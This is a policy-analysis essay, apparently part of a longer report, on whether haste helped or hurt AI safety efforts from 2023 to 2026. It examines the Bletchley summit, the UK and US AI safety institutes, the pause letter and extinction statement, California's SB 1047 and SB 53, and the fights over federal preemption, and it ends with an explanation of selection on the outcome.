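In November 2023, the first reviewers most admired the agreement of 28 countries, including China, on a common text. Three years later, the summit's admirers mention the Institute instead. The Institute would probably have existed without the summit, since ministers had already funded and staffed the Taskforce. But the summit gave it a deadline, a public launch and a set of promises from companies. The summit therefore deserves some credit for the Institute's early access to models, but crediting it with the whole Institute would mean counting one counter-case twice.

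### Would more time have cured the faults?

More than 100 trade unions and civil society organisations called the summit a "missed opportunity" in an open letter, reported by Computer Weekly. They complained that the organisers had prioritised speculative dangers over harms AI was already causing, shut out workers and let big technology companies dominate. Others added that governments had agreed to nothing binding.

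More time would probably not have widened the agenda, because ministers had narrowed it deliberately. They argued that frontier models were improving so fast that governments needed to discuss them at once, and a critic can fairly say that this urgency kept existing harms off the programme. But an organiser with a year to spare could have made the same choice for the same reason. Hawes and Hall also pointed out that no other forum seemed about to take up the longer-term risks, and that the summit had not obviously held back work on the nearer-term ones.

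A related complaint was that the meaning of "frontier" kept shifting and so exempted current products. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, made this point in July and was quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. The companies behind the Frontier Model Forum had defined frontier models as models that exceed the most advanced existing ones. The British organisers included models that "match or exceed" them, so his objection applies less strongly to the summit.

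The timetable did the most damage to consultation. Donelan met a group of civil society organisations in the week before she published the summit's objectives. The four official workshops, which were open to a wider range of people, all took place in October. The government had said that their results would "feed directly into the summit planning", yet the last was held a week before the opening. A workshop in July could have influenced the objectives, but ministers had let two months pass before appointing anyone to run the preparations. The preparations were rushed more because they started late than because the summit was held too early.

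Even so, earlier workshops would not have given critics many more places at the summit, because ministers had limited attendance to suit the kind of discussion they wanted. They could have replaced some executives with union leaders without delaying it. Axios counted three civil society representatives at the table. One of them, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, praised the testing commitments but warned against entrenching a few private companies.

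The lack of binding rules had even less to do with the short preparation time. Sunak did not want to regulate in a hurry, and he was trying to keep China, the United States and the companies in the same process. Carissa Véliz, another of the Oxford academics, said in 2023 that the summit would have been a success if it led to an adequate and binding international agreement. Three further summits have not produced one on frontier AI, so a few more months of preparation in 2023 would hardly have produced one either. Prime Minister Andy Burnham will have most of a year to prepare the compact he wants G20 leaders to adopt in Manchester, but Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that he needs the support of the United States and China.

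## Rapid policy engagement in the United States

American campaigners and officials also moved fast in 2023, with less consistent results than in Britain. OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter is dated 22 March, so the organisers had a text eight days after GPT-4 came out. It eventually drew 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio.

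### The pause letter

People could sign the letter online, and at first the organisers let names appear on the public list before checking them all. According to VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, impostors signed as OpenAI head Sam Altman, Chinese president Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reported that Altman and Bill Gates were at the top of the list before journalists were free to publish. Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the Future of Life Institute, told Pirate Wires that both signatures were fake and that his colleagues had removed them and tightened their checks. Altman's name then appeared again. The organisers stopped displaying new signatures until they could verify each one.

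The organisers were hasty in displaying names without first writing to each prominent signatory. Doing so would have taken a day or two, and they had chosen the publication date themselves. The damage was probably small, since nobody seems to have decided for or against a pause because of a forged signature, but the forgeries gave reporters an easy reason to mock the letter in its first week.

More consultation might also have prevented a quarrel with researchers whose work the letter cited. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four of them raised concerns within days. One critic, the linguist Emily Bender, said the letter misused a paper she had co-written. The paper was about harm from existing language models, but the letter cited it to support a warning about AI that competes with humans. Sending her a draft in advance would have revealed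 the problem, though it would not have won her over, because she thought the real dangers were concentrated power, oppression and damage to the environment. Some signatories also had doubts. Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI, signed and then said he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) presented the pause as a specific request. Bengio told reporters that governments needed the six months to learn how to audit AI systems. No laboratory paused. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months after its release that he had not expected it to stop the companies. On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, credited it with sparking a global debate. The letter attracted enormous attention, but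 both men were describing its purpose after the request had failed.

The letter's clearest link to government is in Europe. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on technology law distanced themselves from the letter's more alarming claims but agreed that AI needed urgent political attention. They asked President Biden and the head of the European Commission to call a world summit. Britain announced a summit in June on its own initiative, so the letter may have helped make such a meeting seem reasonable without causing it.

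### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May, nine weeks after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. They included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, the Center's announcement on the EA Forum.

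The Center for AI Safety had gathered these names before it released the statement. The statement proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about pauses, licences or treaties could all sign. Its stated aim was to make extreme risks a respectable subject for public discussion. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* compared the signatories to the nuclear scientists who had debated the atomic bomb before anyone built one.

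Both groups felt short of time and published in the same spring, so the forged signatures reflect how the Future of Life Institute ran its letter more than urgency. But the Center also had the easier task, because company heads could sign its one-sentence statement without giving anything up, whereas the pause letter asked them to stop their most important project.

The statement had a visible effect on the British government. Sunak shared it online and said that ministers were looking at it "very carefully", and eight days after its release ministers cited it when they announced the summit. Sunak also reportedly questioned three company heads about it in Downing Street, but that meeting took place on 24 May, six days before the Center published the statement. Either he knew of it early or people who were there later conflated two events. The response in Washington was vaguer. The White House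 press secretary said only that the country had to reduce AI's risks before it could enjoy the benefits.

### An executive order that lasted 448 days

By then Biden's staff were dealing directly with the companies. On 21 July 2023 seven of them made voluntary promises about safety, and the White House said it was preparing an executive order, an instruction from the president to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress. Biden signed it 101 days later, on 30 October. It filled more than 100 pages and covered subjects from civil rights to biological weapons. For frontier AI, it used a Cold War defence production law to make companies tell the government when they trained very large models and share their safety test results.

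President Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, told reporters that Biden did not want the government to work at its normal pace on AI. People close to the AI safety movement had some influence on Biden's executive order on AI. Politico reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had played an important part in drafting the order. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, then the main funder of AI safety work. Since the order also dealt with discrimination, jobs and privacy, many other groups could claim some credit for it.

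Donald Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). In the 448 days it was in force, agencies completed more than 100 of its tasks, by the White House's own count. But the Commerce Department did not propose detailed rules for the companies' reports until September 2024, and it never finished them.

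The order was quick to make because it needed only the president's signature, but that also let the next president cancel it quickly. More consultation would probably not have saved it, because Republicans, who had promised to repeal it in their 2024 election platform, objected to its aims rather than its drafting. A law would have been much harder to undo, but Congress had not passed one on frontier AI by the end of 2026. In September that year, Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman leading the main attempt, called the work "a frustratingly slow process" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The realistic alternative to the order in 2023 was therefore no federal rule.

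Trump later returned in part to Biden's approach. In June 2026 he signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to their models, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted. His officials now wanted to see frontier models before their public release, but they asked companies for access, whereas Biden had required companies to report.

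### The American institute

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order and one day before Sunak launched the British one. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a science agency within the Commerce Department. It got a director in February 2024 and a budget of $10 million in March, and in August it signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The British institute had begun testing models by February 2024.

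The American institute continued after the executive order ended. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and declared that standards would no longer limit innovators. Yet its main job appeared largely unchanged, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. It would still test models under voluntary agreements, focusing on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to resist foreign regulation of American technology, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*.

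The center's troubles grew in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos and similar models made AI testing a matter of national security. In April a former Anthropic researcher took over as director, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with his old employer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In June officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models. The next director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

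In the autumn Trump ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), and the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. A month later the center still had no permanent head, and its budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Some critics feared the White House would soften or suppress the center's findings. Others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money and attention.

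Politicians founded the two institutes in the same week, under the same pressure and without passing a law. The British institute has kept its budget, its chair and most of its independence of judgement, while the American one has changed leaders repeatedly and can no longer publish. Funding, the British institute's larger technical staff and the interest that three successive prime ministers took in it explain this difference better than haste does, since both institutes were founded quickly.

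The American institute has also had some success. In June it was still evaluating models for other parts of the government, and OpenAI was urging officials to preserve the institute's powers. When Mythos alarmed the White House, the government already had a group of people who knew how to test such a model. A consortium of companies and universities that the institute set up in 2024 has fewer visible results. It grew to about 280 members, but FedScoop, in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, could find no public record of what it had accomplished.

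### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of its sponsors, which in California are groups that help write and promote a bill. Legislators passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it targeted only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

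Newsom also asked a group of experts what to do instead. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report serious incidents, that outsiders check their claims, and that the law protect whistleblowers. Wiener then expanded SB 53, a narrower bill he had introduced in January, to include much of this advice. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

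| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 7 February 2024 | 7 January 2025 |
| Governor's decision | Veto, 29 September 2024 | Signature, 29 September 2025 |
| Days from introduction to decision | 235 | 265 |
| Developers covered | Those spending over $100 million to train a very large model | Those training very large models, with the heaviest duties for firms earning over $500 million a year |
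| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent disasters, be able to shut a model down, pay for yearly audits | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| Main penalty | Lawsuits by the state, including over disasters | Fines of up to $1 million for each breach |

SB 53 was in progress only 30 days longer than SB 1047, so it was hardly slow. Wiener made his most important additions to it in the summer, and Newsom signed it 104 days after the experts published their final report. The preparation was slow, as it was for the fast-deciding executives Eisenhardt studied.

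The extra time probably also didn't fix the fault Newsom had named, since SB 53 still selects developers by the size of their models, and now by their revenue as well. The larger change was in developers' obligations. SB 1047 would have let the state sue a developer whose carelessness led to a disaster, whereas SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish their plans and follow them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after giving SB 1047 only cautious support. Wiener's second attempt succeeded partly because he had better advice and partly because he accepted a weaker bill.

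Wiener consulted people on SB 1047, though not enough to satisfy the governor. He published an outline in September 2023, nearly five months before he introduced the bill, and he weakened the bill in August 2024 to meet objections from companies. A critic could still call it a typical result of urgency, an ambitious bill whose backers had not won over enough experts outside their own circle. Li's case partly supports that criticism, since she became useful to the cause only after she had helped to oppose the bill.

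Although Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill probably helped SB 53 pass. He announced the expert group along with the veto, two of the groups that sponsored SB 1047 went on to sponsor SB 53, and companies that had fought over liability could see a milder option. A modest bill might have passed in 2024 and saved a year, but without the quarrel over SB 1047, Newsom would have had much less reason to commission the advice that made SB 53 acceptable to him.

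SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI. In June 2026 Obernolte and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, released a draft federal bill that shared some of SB 53's wording. The draft would make AI companies with revenue above $500 million publish a "frontier AI framework", the term SB 53 uses. It also used SB 53's figures to define a catastrophe, which are harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). It would have suspended state laws like SB 53 for three years.

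### The federal ban on state AI laws

Republicans had first tried to block state AI regulation a year earlier, on harsher terms. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI to Trump's large tax and spending bill, which the House passed that month. Party leaders wanted Trump to sign the bill by 4 July, so opponents had about seven weeks to get the ban removed. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

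The victory was harder than the margin suggests. Two days earlier Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate. It would have shortened the ban to five years and made exceptions for laws protecting children and performers. She abandoned the deal the next day because she thought the exceptions were too weak. With no majority left for the ban, even Cruz voted to remove it. If Blackburn had kept to the compromise, the vote might have been close.

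AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) called Senator Marsha Blackburn "instrumental" in defeating the proposed ban on state AI regulation. She said she wanted to protect children, online privacy and Tennessee's musicians, who were seeking safeguards against AI imitations of their voices. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress opposing the ban, and 17 Republican governors joined them in June. Child-safety groups, unions and some of Trump's populist supporters also lobbied against it.

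AI safety groups belonged to this coalition but did not lead it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and Encode, a sponsor of SB 1047, worked against the ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the New York Times that ten years was far too long. The safety groups could supply technical arguments that a governor's office might lack. But governors and attorneys general were defending their own powers, and Republican senators had more reason to listen to them than to people worried about extinction. The ban would probably have failed even without the safety groups.

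The campaign is also a weak counterexample because Congress set the deadline. Opponents would have had to act by early July even if they expected AI to develop slowly. But the campaign does show that AI safety groups can work quickly with people who do not share their main fear, contrary to what the insularity critique would suggest.

Supporters of a ban on state AI laws tried to put one into the annual defence bill later in 2025 and failed again. In an executive order on 11 December, Trump then told the attorney general to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national standard to replace state rules. In July the Federal Trade Commission,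 which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that existing federal law overrides some of those rules.

None of these steps was a law, but they still put pressure on states. Colorado had passed a broad AI act in 2024. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a milder law based on notifying people. The privacy group EPIC said the rewrite removed important safety and testing requirements. Colorado had been reconsidering the act for some time, so the lawsuits may have been only part of the reason for the change.

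Congressional proposals to override state AI safety rules came to offer more federal oversight in return. The 2025 ban would have lasted ten years without replacing the state rules with federal ones. The June 2026 draft proposed three years and, in return, would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. It would also have given CAISI legal standing and $100 million a year.

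The draft still did not satisfy many of the people who had fought the earlier ban. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The country's main union federation, the AFL-CIO, opposed any limit on the states, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the draft a "generational mistake", as quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

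The Senate vote helped the states by giving them more time. At a debate in May, Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, said that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets" to override state laws, because there are more of them to displace (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). Mythos and a series of hacking incidents also contributed to the better offer by making politicians more nervous about AI.

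Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills and put the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan has been rewriting the act so that it overrides only weaker state laws, and she may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would also make companies disclose when their AI systems help to build new ones with little human involvement, a long-standing concern of the AI safety movement. California could then keep the parts of SB 53 that are stricter than the federal rules, but Congress would still have to settle who decides which law is stricter.

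## Whether speed helped

To judge whether speed contributed to the Institute's success, we have to imagine the same people starting six or twelve months later with the same money and political backing. The table shows each step delayed, with the gaps between steps unchanged.

| Step | Actual date | Six months later | Twelve months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers promise £100 million | 24 April 2023 | 24 October 2023 | 24 April 2024 |
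| Ministers appoint Hogarth | 18 June 2023 | 18 December 2023 | 18 June 2024 |
| Sunak opens the Institute | 2 November 2023 | 2 May 2024 | 2 November 2024 |
| Hogarth reports pre-deployment testing | 5 February 2024 | 5 August 2024 | 5 February 2025 |

Sunak lost the general election on 4 July 2024. With a six-month delay, he would have opened the Institute nine weeks before the vote. With a twelve-month delay, ministers would have appointed Hogarth 16 days before it, and a Labour government would have had to finish setting up the Institute.

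If political support had lasted despite the delay, it alone would probably have done limited damage. The Institute would have missed some of the models released in 2024, which were much less dangerous than those of 2026. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the staff would have been working for about 23 months instead of 29. They might have needed more than six days to report on it, but they would still have had tests to run.

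A delay matters more when models improve quickly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. The cyber tasks that models can finish would become 1.7 times longer over six months under the Institute's first estimate of the doubling time, and at least 2.3 times longer under its later, shorter estimate. An institute that started six months late would face noticeably stronger models at each stage of its development, unless it caught up by borrowing other people's tests.

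The case for acting quickly is stronger for setting up a team of testers than for writing detailed rules, because testers can change their methods more easily than legislators can change a law. For example, some governments decide which models to regulate by how much computing power developers use to train them. But developers can now also improve a model by giving it more computing power while it works on an answer, so those thresholds may miss some capable models.

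### The policy window of 2023

Defenders of speed can also argue that the political support would not have lasted. This argument draws on the theory of policy windows that political scientist John Kingdon set out in 1984. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, explains that Kingdon saw three largely independent "streams" in politics. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem that government should solve. In the policy stream, experts develop solutions, often before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and pressure from interest groups.

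A measure can get onto the government's agenda during the brief periods when the three streams meet. A crisis can bring them together, and so can "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote a proposal and watch for a chance to get it adopted. If nobody has a solution ready, attention usually moves to another problem before anyone can develop one.

Britain had all three ingredients in 2023. ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by early that year, and GPT-4 came out in March. Researchers outside government already knew how to test models for some dangerous abilities. Sunak had many connections in Silicon Valley and had become prime minister only weeks before ChatGPT's release, according to Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman's *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy.

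Public attention alone did not open the window, however. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, the government called specific regulation of such models "premature" in a policy paper. Signé cites research by Thomas Birkland, who found that a dramatic event only sometimes opens a window, depending partly on whether organised groups are ready to use it. Another researcher, Schiff, found that public attention to AI on social media influenced the American Congress when people discussed the economy but not when they discussed ethics. If British politics works similarly, excitement about ChatGPT explains the Taskforce's original economic purpose better than its later focus on safety. The heads of three AI companies probably did more to change that purpose when they warned Sunak in May and suggested that Britain could lead a summit.

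Later scholars divided Kingdon's window into an agenda window, when a proposal gets serious attention, and a decision window, when its supporters can get it adopted. This distinction helps explain why Britain got an institute but no law. Ministers could found the Institute on their own authority, so they needed only a few months of attention. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models, and the new government put them on its agenda that July, but it had not passed a bill by autumn 2026.

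Kingdon's theory is easier to illustrate than to test. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2017) complained that most scholars apply it superficially because its flexible concepts suit almost any case. It is circular to infer from a quick decision that a policy window must have been open. Later attempts at the same action would be better evidence.

### Did the window close?

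Later summits provide evidence on whether speed helped at Bletchley. Governments met again in Seoul about six months later, and China did not sign the Seoul Declaration, according to Ritchie and colleagues. China signed the next declaration, in Paris in February 2025, but the American and British governments refused. Of the first three summits, only Bletchley produced a main declaration that both China and the United States signed. A twelve-month delay would have moved Bletchley's opening to four days before the election that returned Trump to the White House.

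The Seoul and Paris texts had different subjects and wording, so China might have accepted the Bletchley text in May 2024. But the record suggests that autumn 2023 was an unusually good time to seek agreement.

The evidence that the Institute needed an early start is weaker. Labour kept it and asked Clifford, who had helped prepare the summit, to write a plan for using AI in Britain. Labour wanted to regulate AI companies, so it would probably also have been willing to create a body to test their models. But keeping an institute is easier than founding one, and Labour soon became less eager to regulate. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may have feared losing foreign investment. A testing body would have frightened investors less than a law, but ministers might have delayed it too.

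Ministers' claims that time is short are little help in judging whether speed helped. Officials described a "narrow window" for action at Bletchley in 2023. Three years later, Coleman and Lawrence, in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, quoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that nations had "a narrow window" to shape AI, and called Burnham's new AI Taskforce "a rare opportunity". Either the window had reopened, or politicians make this claim routinely.

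### Deadlines and first movers

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day of the summit. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he argued that deadlines matter in large technology companies as much as in governments, because people in bureaucracies need to have something ready for them. He also suggested that the summit had pushed the United States into publishing its most detailed AI policy just before it began.

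The dates fit his argument. Seven companies published safety policies five days before the summit, and Biden signed his executive order two days before it. But the White House had announced in July that it was preparing the order, so the summit may have affected only when Biden signed it.

Martin's argument supports setting a date more than setting an early one. A summit in May 2024 would also have given officials a deadline, as later meetings did. South Korea announced its institute at the Seoul summit, and France created one ten days before the Paris summit. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the American think tank CSIS, recommended using two forthcoming meetings as deadlines for joint work.

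Britain had not bid against other countries to host the summit, so, as Martin pointed out, the summit did not take the place of a better one elsewhere. Critics can still ask whether Britain could have prepared more carefully.

Britain may also have gained influence by acting first. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Araujo, Fort and Guest grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as small technical bodies without regulatory powers, and concluded that the British process had heavily influenced all three. The Star reported that Australia opened an institute the year after Jade Leung's visit.

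Britain's example had less influence on other bodies. The European Union began designing an institution to govern AI in 2021, and Singapore gave new duties to a centre it had founded in 2022. Araujo and colleagues also did not settle why so many governments created these bodies, so their work cannot show how many would have done so without Britain's example.

When countries copy another country's institute, they also copy its weaknesses. Critics of the early institutes thought the institutes neglected bias, duplicated existing standards bodies and worked so closely with companies that they might lose their impartiality. A government that expects to be copied therefore has reason to design its institute more carefully, as well as to hurry.

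### Explanations other than speed

**Sunak's support** gave Hogarth an experienced civil servant to run the Taskforce and access to company leaders. It would have been just as useful to a slower team, but only while Sunak remained in office. By law he had to hold an election by January 2025, and could call one earlier. His support therefore contributed to the success, and the risk of losing it gave his staff a good reason to hurry.

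**Money** would have helped even if it had come later. CSIS put the British institute's budget at about £50 million a year in 2024, while most comparable institutes had around $10 million. A year after opening, the AI Security Institute recalled that "there was no playbook" when it started. Another government could have spent the same sum at least as well a year later, with Britain's experience to learn from.

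**Recruitment** is a stronger argument for starting early. Most of the civil servants would probably have been available later. Nate Burnikell, the Taskforce's head of safety, had previously worked on the government's Covid and Ukraine taskforces, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. Specialist researchers were much scarcer. Paul Christiano was on the Taskforce's advisory board in September 2023, but by April 2024 he had joined the leadership of the American institute. If Britain had started recruiting that spring, it would have competed with another government for the same few people.

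**The developers' goodwill** did not depend on an early start. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, more than a year after they had promised access to Britain. The developers did benefit from testers who worked quickly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would once have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong", but that British staff began large-scale tests as soon as they received a model. His company had an interest in staying on good terms with its testers, and an institute that took two years to open could also have learned to test quickly.

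The Tribune reported that by 2026 goodwill alone was not enough to keep access, and British officials also had to work with the American government. In those talks, the Institute's proven skill probably mattered more than how quickly ministers had set it up.

**Earlier policy work**, to which Clark had contributed, gave ministers ideas to use. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) urged governments to build their own capacity to measure AI systems. They predicted that surprises would otherwise lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". They proposed starting with small pilot projects and expected governments to examine products already on sale. The Institute went further by testing unreleased models.

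In 2018 a House of Lords committee had already suggested holding a summit in London by the end of 2019, though on the ethical use of AI. Ministers did not act on the proposal for five years, which suggests that good preparation achieves little until someone in power wants the result. The preparation also made it possible to act quickly in 2023.

### Institutes in other countries

Other countries created similar bodies at different times, but there are too few to show what effect speed had. The table describes six of them, mostly as they stood in autumn 2024.

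| Body | Announced | First substantial test results | Staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | October 2023 | May 2024, after 207 days | Over 30 technical staff | About £50 million a year |
| American institute | November 2023 | November 2024, after 384 days, jointly with Britain | About 12 | $10 million a year |
| Japanese institute | February 2024 | None by October 2024 | About 23 | Unclear |
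| Canadian institute | April 2024 | None by October 2024 | Unclear | C$50 million over five years |
| Singaporean institute | May 2024 | Unclear, but had released a testing toolkit | Unclear | About S$10 million a year |
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | Unclear, still being set up | About 50 planned for its safety unit | €46.5 million to set up |

Some of these figures are uncertain. For example, Araujo and colleagues list £100 million for the British institute until 2030, whereas CSIS relied on its own sources for the much higher estimate. The higher estimate fits better with ministers' 2023 promise to maintain the institute's yearly funding.

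Britain published results first, but it also had far more money. The American government announced its institute within a week of Sunak's speech and gave it less than a sixth of the British budget. The American institute's first published test, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was a joint project with Britain's AI Security Institute, which announced it on 19 November 2024.

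The comparison also depends on the start date used. The British team had begun work as the Taskforce, and it published substantial results 392 days after the promise of £100 million. That is slightly longer than the American institute took from its announcement.

The bodies also had different jobs. Japan's institute planned to use other countries' research instead of doing its own. The EU AI Office enforces a law on AI. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* points out that the office and Singapore's institute both have to balance safety against promoting innovation. So published tests, though a fair measure of the British institute, are a poor measure of a regulator.

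Statistical analysis would not solve the problem. The six bodies differ in at least five ways that could affect their results: starting date, budget, staff, duties and access to leading AI companies. A simple formula with a weight for each of these, plus a starting value, has six unknown numbers, so an analyst could almost always make it match the six results exactly, even if its account of the causes were completely wrong.

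The cases also influenced one another. Later institutes could use British software and learn from British staff, so a late starter may have done well because Britain started early. Australia's government announced its institute in November 2025, and its agreement with Britain six months later made staff exchanges possible, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

Canada and Australia would make a fairer comparison. They announced their institutes about 19 months apart, with modest budgets, and neither country is home to one of the largest AI developers. But Britain had already gone first, so even a careful study of the two would measure only the disadvantage of following late.

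### Early, quick or with little consultation

People who credit speed for the British results may mean that ministers started early, that they built things quickly once they started, or that they consulted few people. A government can do any of these without the others.

The evidence is strongest that starting early helped. Britain held the summit when China and the United States were willing to sign the same text, and it recruited researchers before other governments were competing for them. The Institute also had more than two years of practice before it tested Mythos.

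The main danger of starting early is preparing for the wrong threat. Martin recalled that governments once worried, in good faith, about a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" and neglected the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data on an industrial scale. The Institute's early focus on cyberattacks and biological weapons was partly a gamble in 2023, though it looks sensible in 2026.

There is less reason to think that ministers needed to build the Institute quickly. They promised its first funding 437 days before the election and opened it 192 days after that promise. They could have taken twice as long and still opened it under Sunak, although it would not have been ready to launch at the summit, and nobody in 2023 knew when the election would be.

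Building the Institute quickly may have left it less secure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates its resilience as "strained" because it has no basis in law and its mandate changed twice in 15 months. But a slower start would probably not have given it a basis in law either.

Consulting few people has the least evidence in its favour. It can help a measure survive by keeping opponents out, and Signé notes that policy entrepreneurs sometimes limit who takes part for this reason. This may have helped Sunak over China, because a longer debate would have given opponents in his own party more time to organise.

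Otherwise, consulting more widely would have had little downside for him. He could have taken a few days' advice from testers on model weights, or held an earlier round of workshops, without delaying the summit.

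## Whether critics count only failures

The last premise in the defence of urgency is that critics judge it from failures alone. Social scientists call this error selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases because they failed, or because they succeeded, and then inferring what causes failure or success. The political scientist Barbara Geddes warned about it in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Scholars had noticed that the governments of fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore suppressed trade unions, and some concluded that this helped growth. Geddes looked at a much wider range of developing countries and found little sign of such a link, since many had suppressed unions without growing unusually fast.

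### One list, three different movements

Suppose that people in a movement took 80 actions, 60 of them urgent and 20 unhurried, with these results:

| | Urgent | Unhurried | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Succeeded | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Failure rate | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Urgent actions failed at the same rate as unhurried ones, but most actions were urgent, so most failures were too. A critic who looks only at the 20 failures finds that 15 of them, or 75 per cent, were urgent, and could wrongly conclude that urgency made failure more likely.

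The critic cannot correct this by studying the failures more closely, because the missing information is about the actions that succeeded. The same 20 failures could have come from movements in which urgency was harmful, harmless or even helpful:

| Urgent actions | Unhurried actions | Urgent failure rate | Unhurried failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| 60 | 20 | 25% | 25% |
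| 70 | 10 | 21% | 50% |

A defender who answers with a list of the 45 urgent successes doesn't establish the failure rate either. The same list is consistent with a rate of 10 per cent, if five other urgent actions failed, or 50 per cent, if 45 did.

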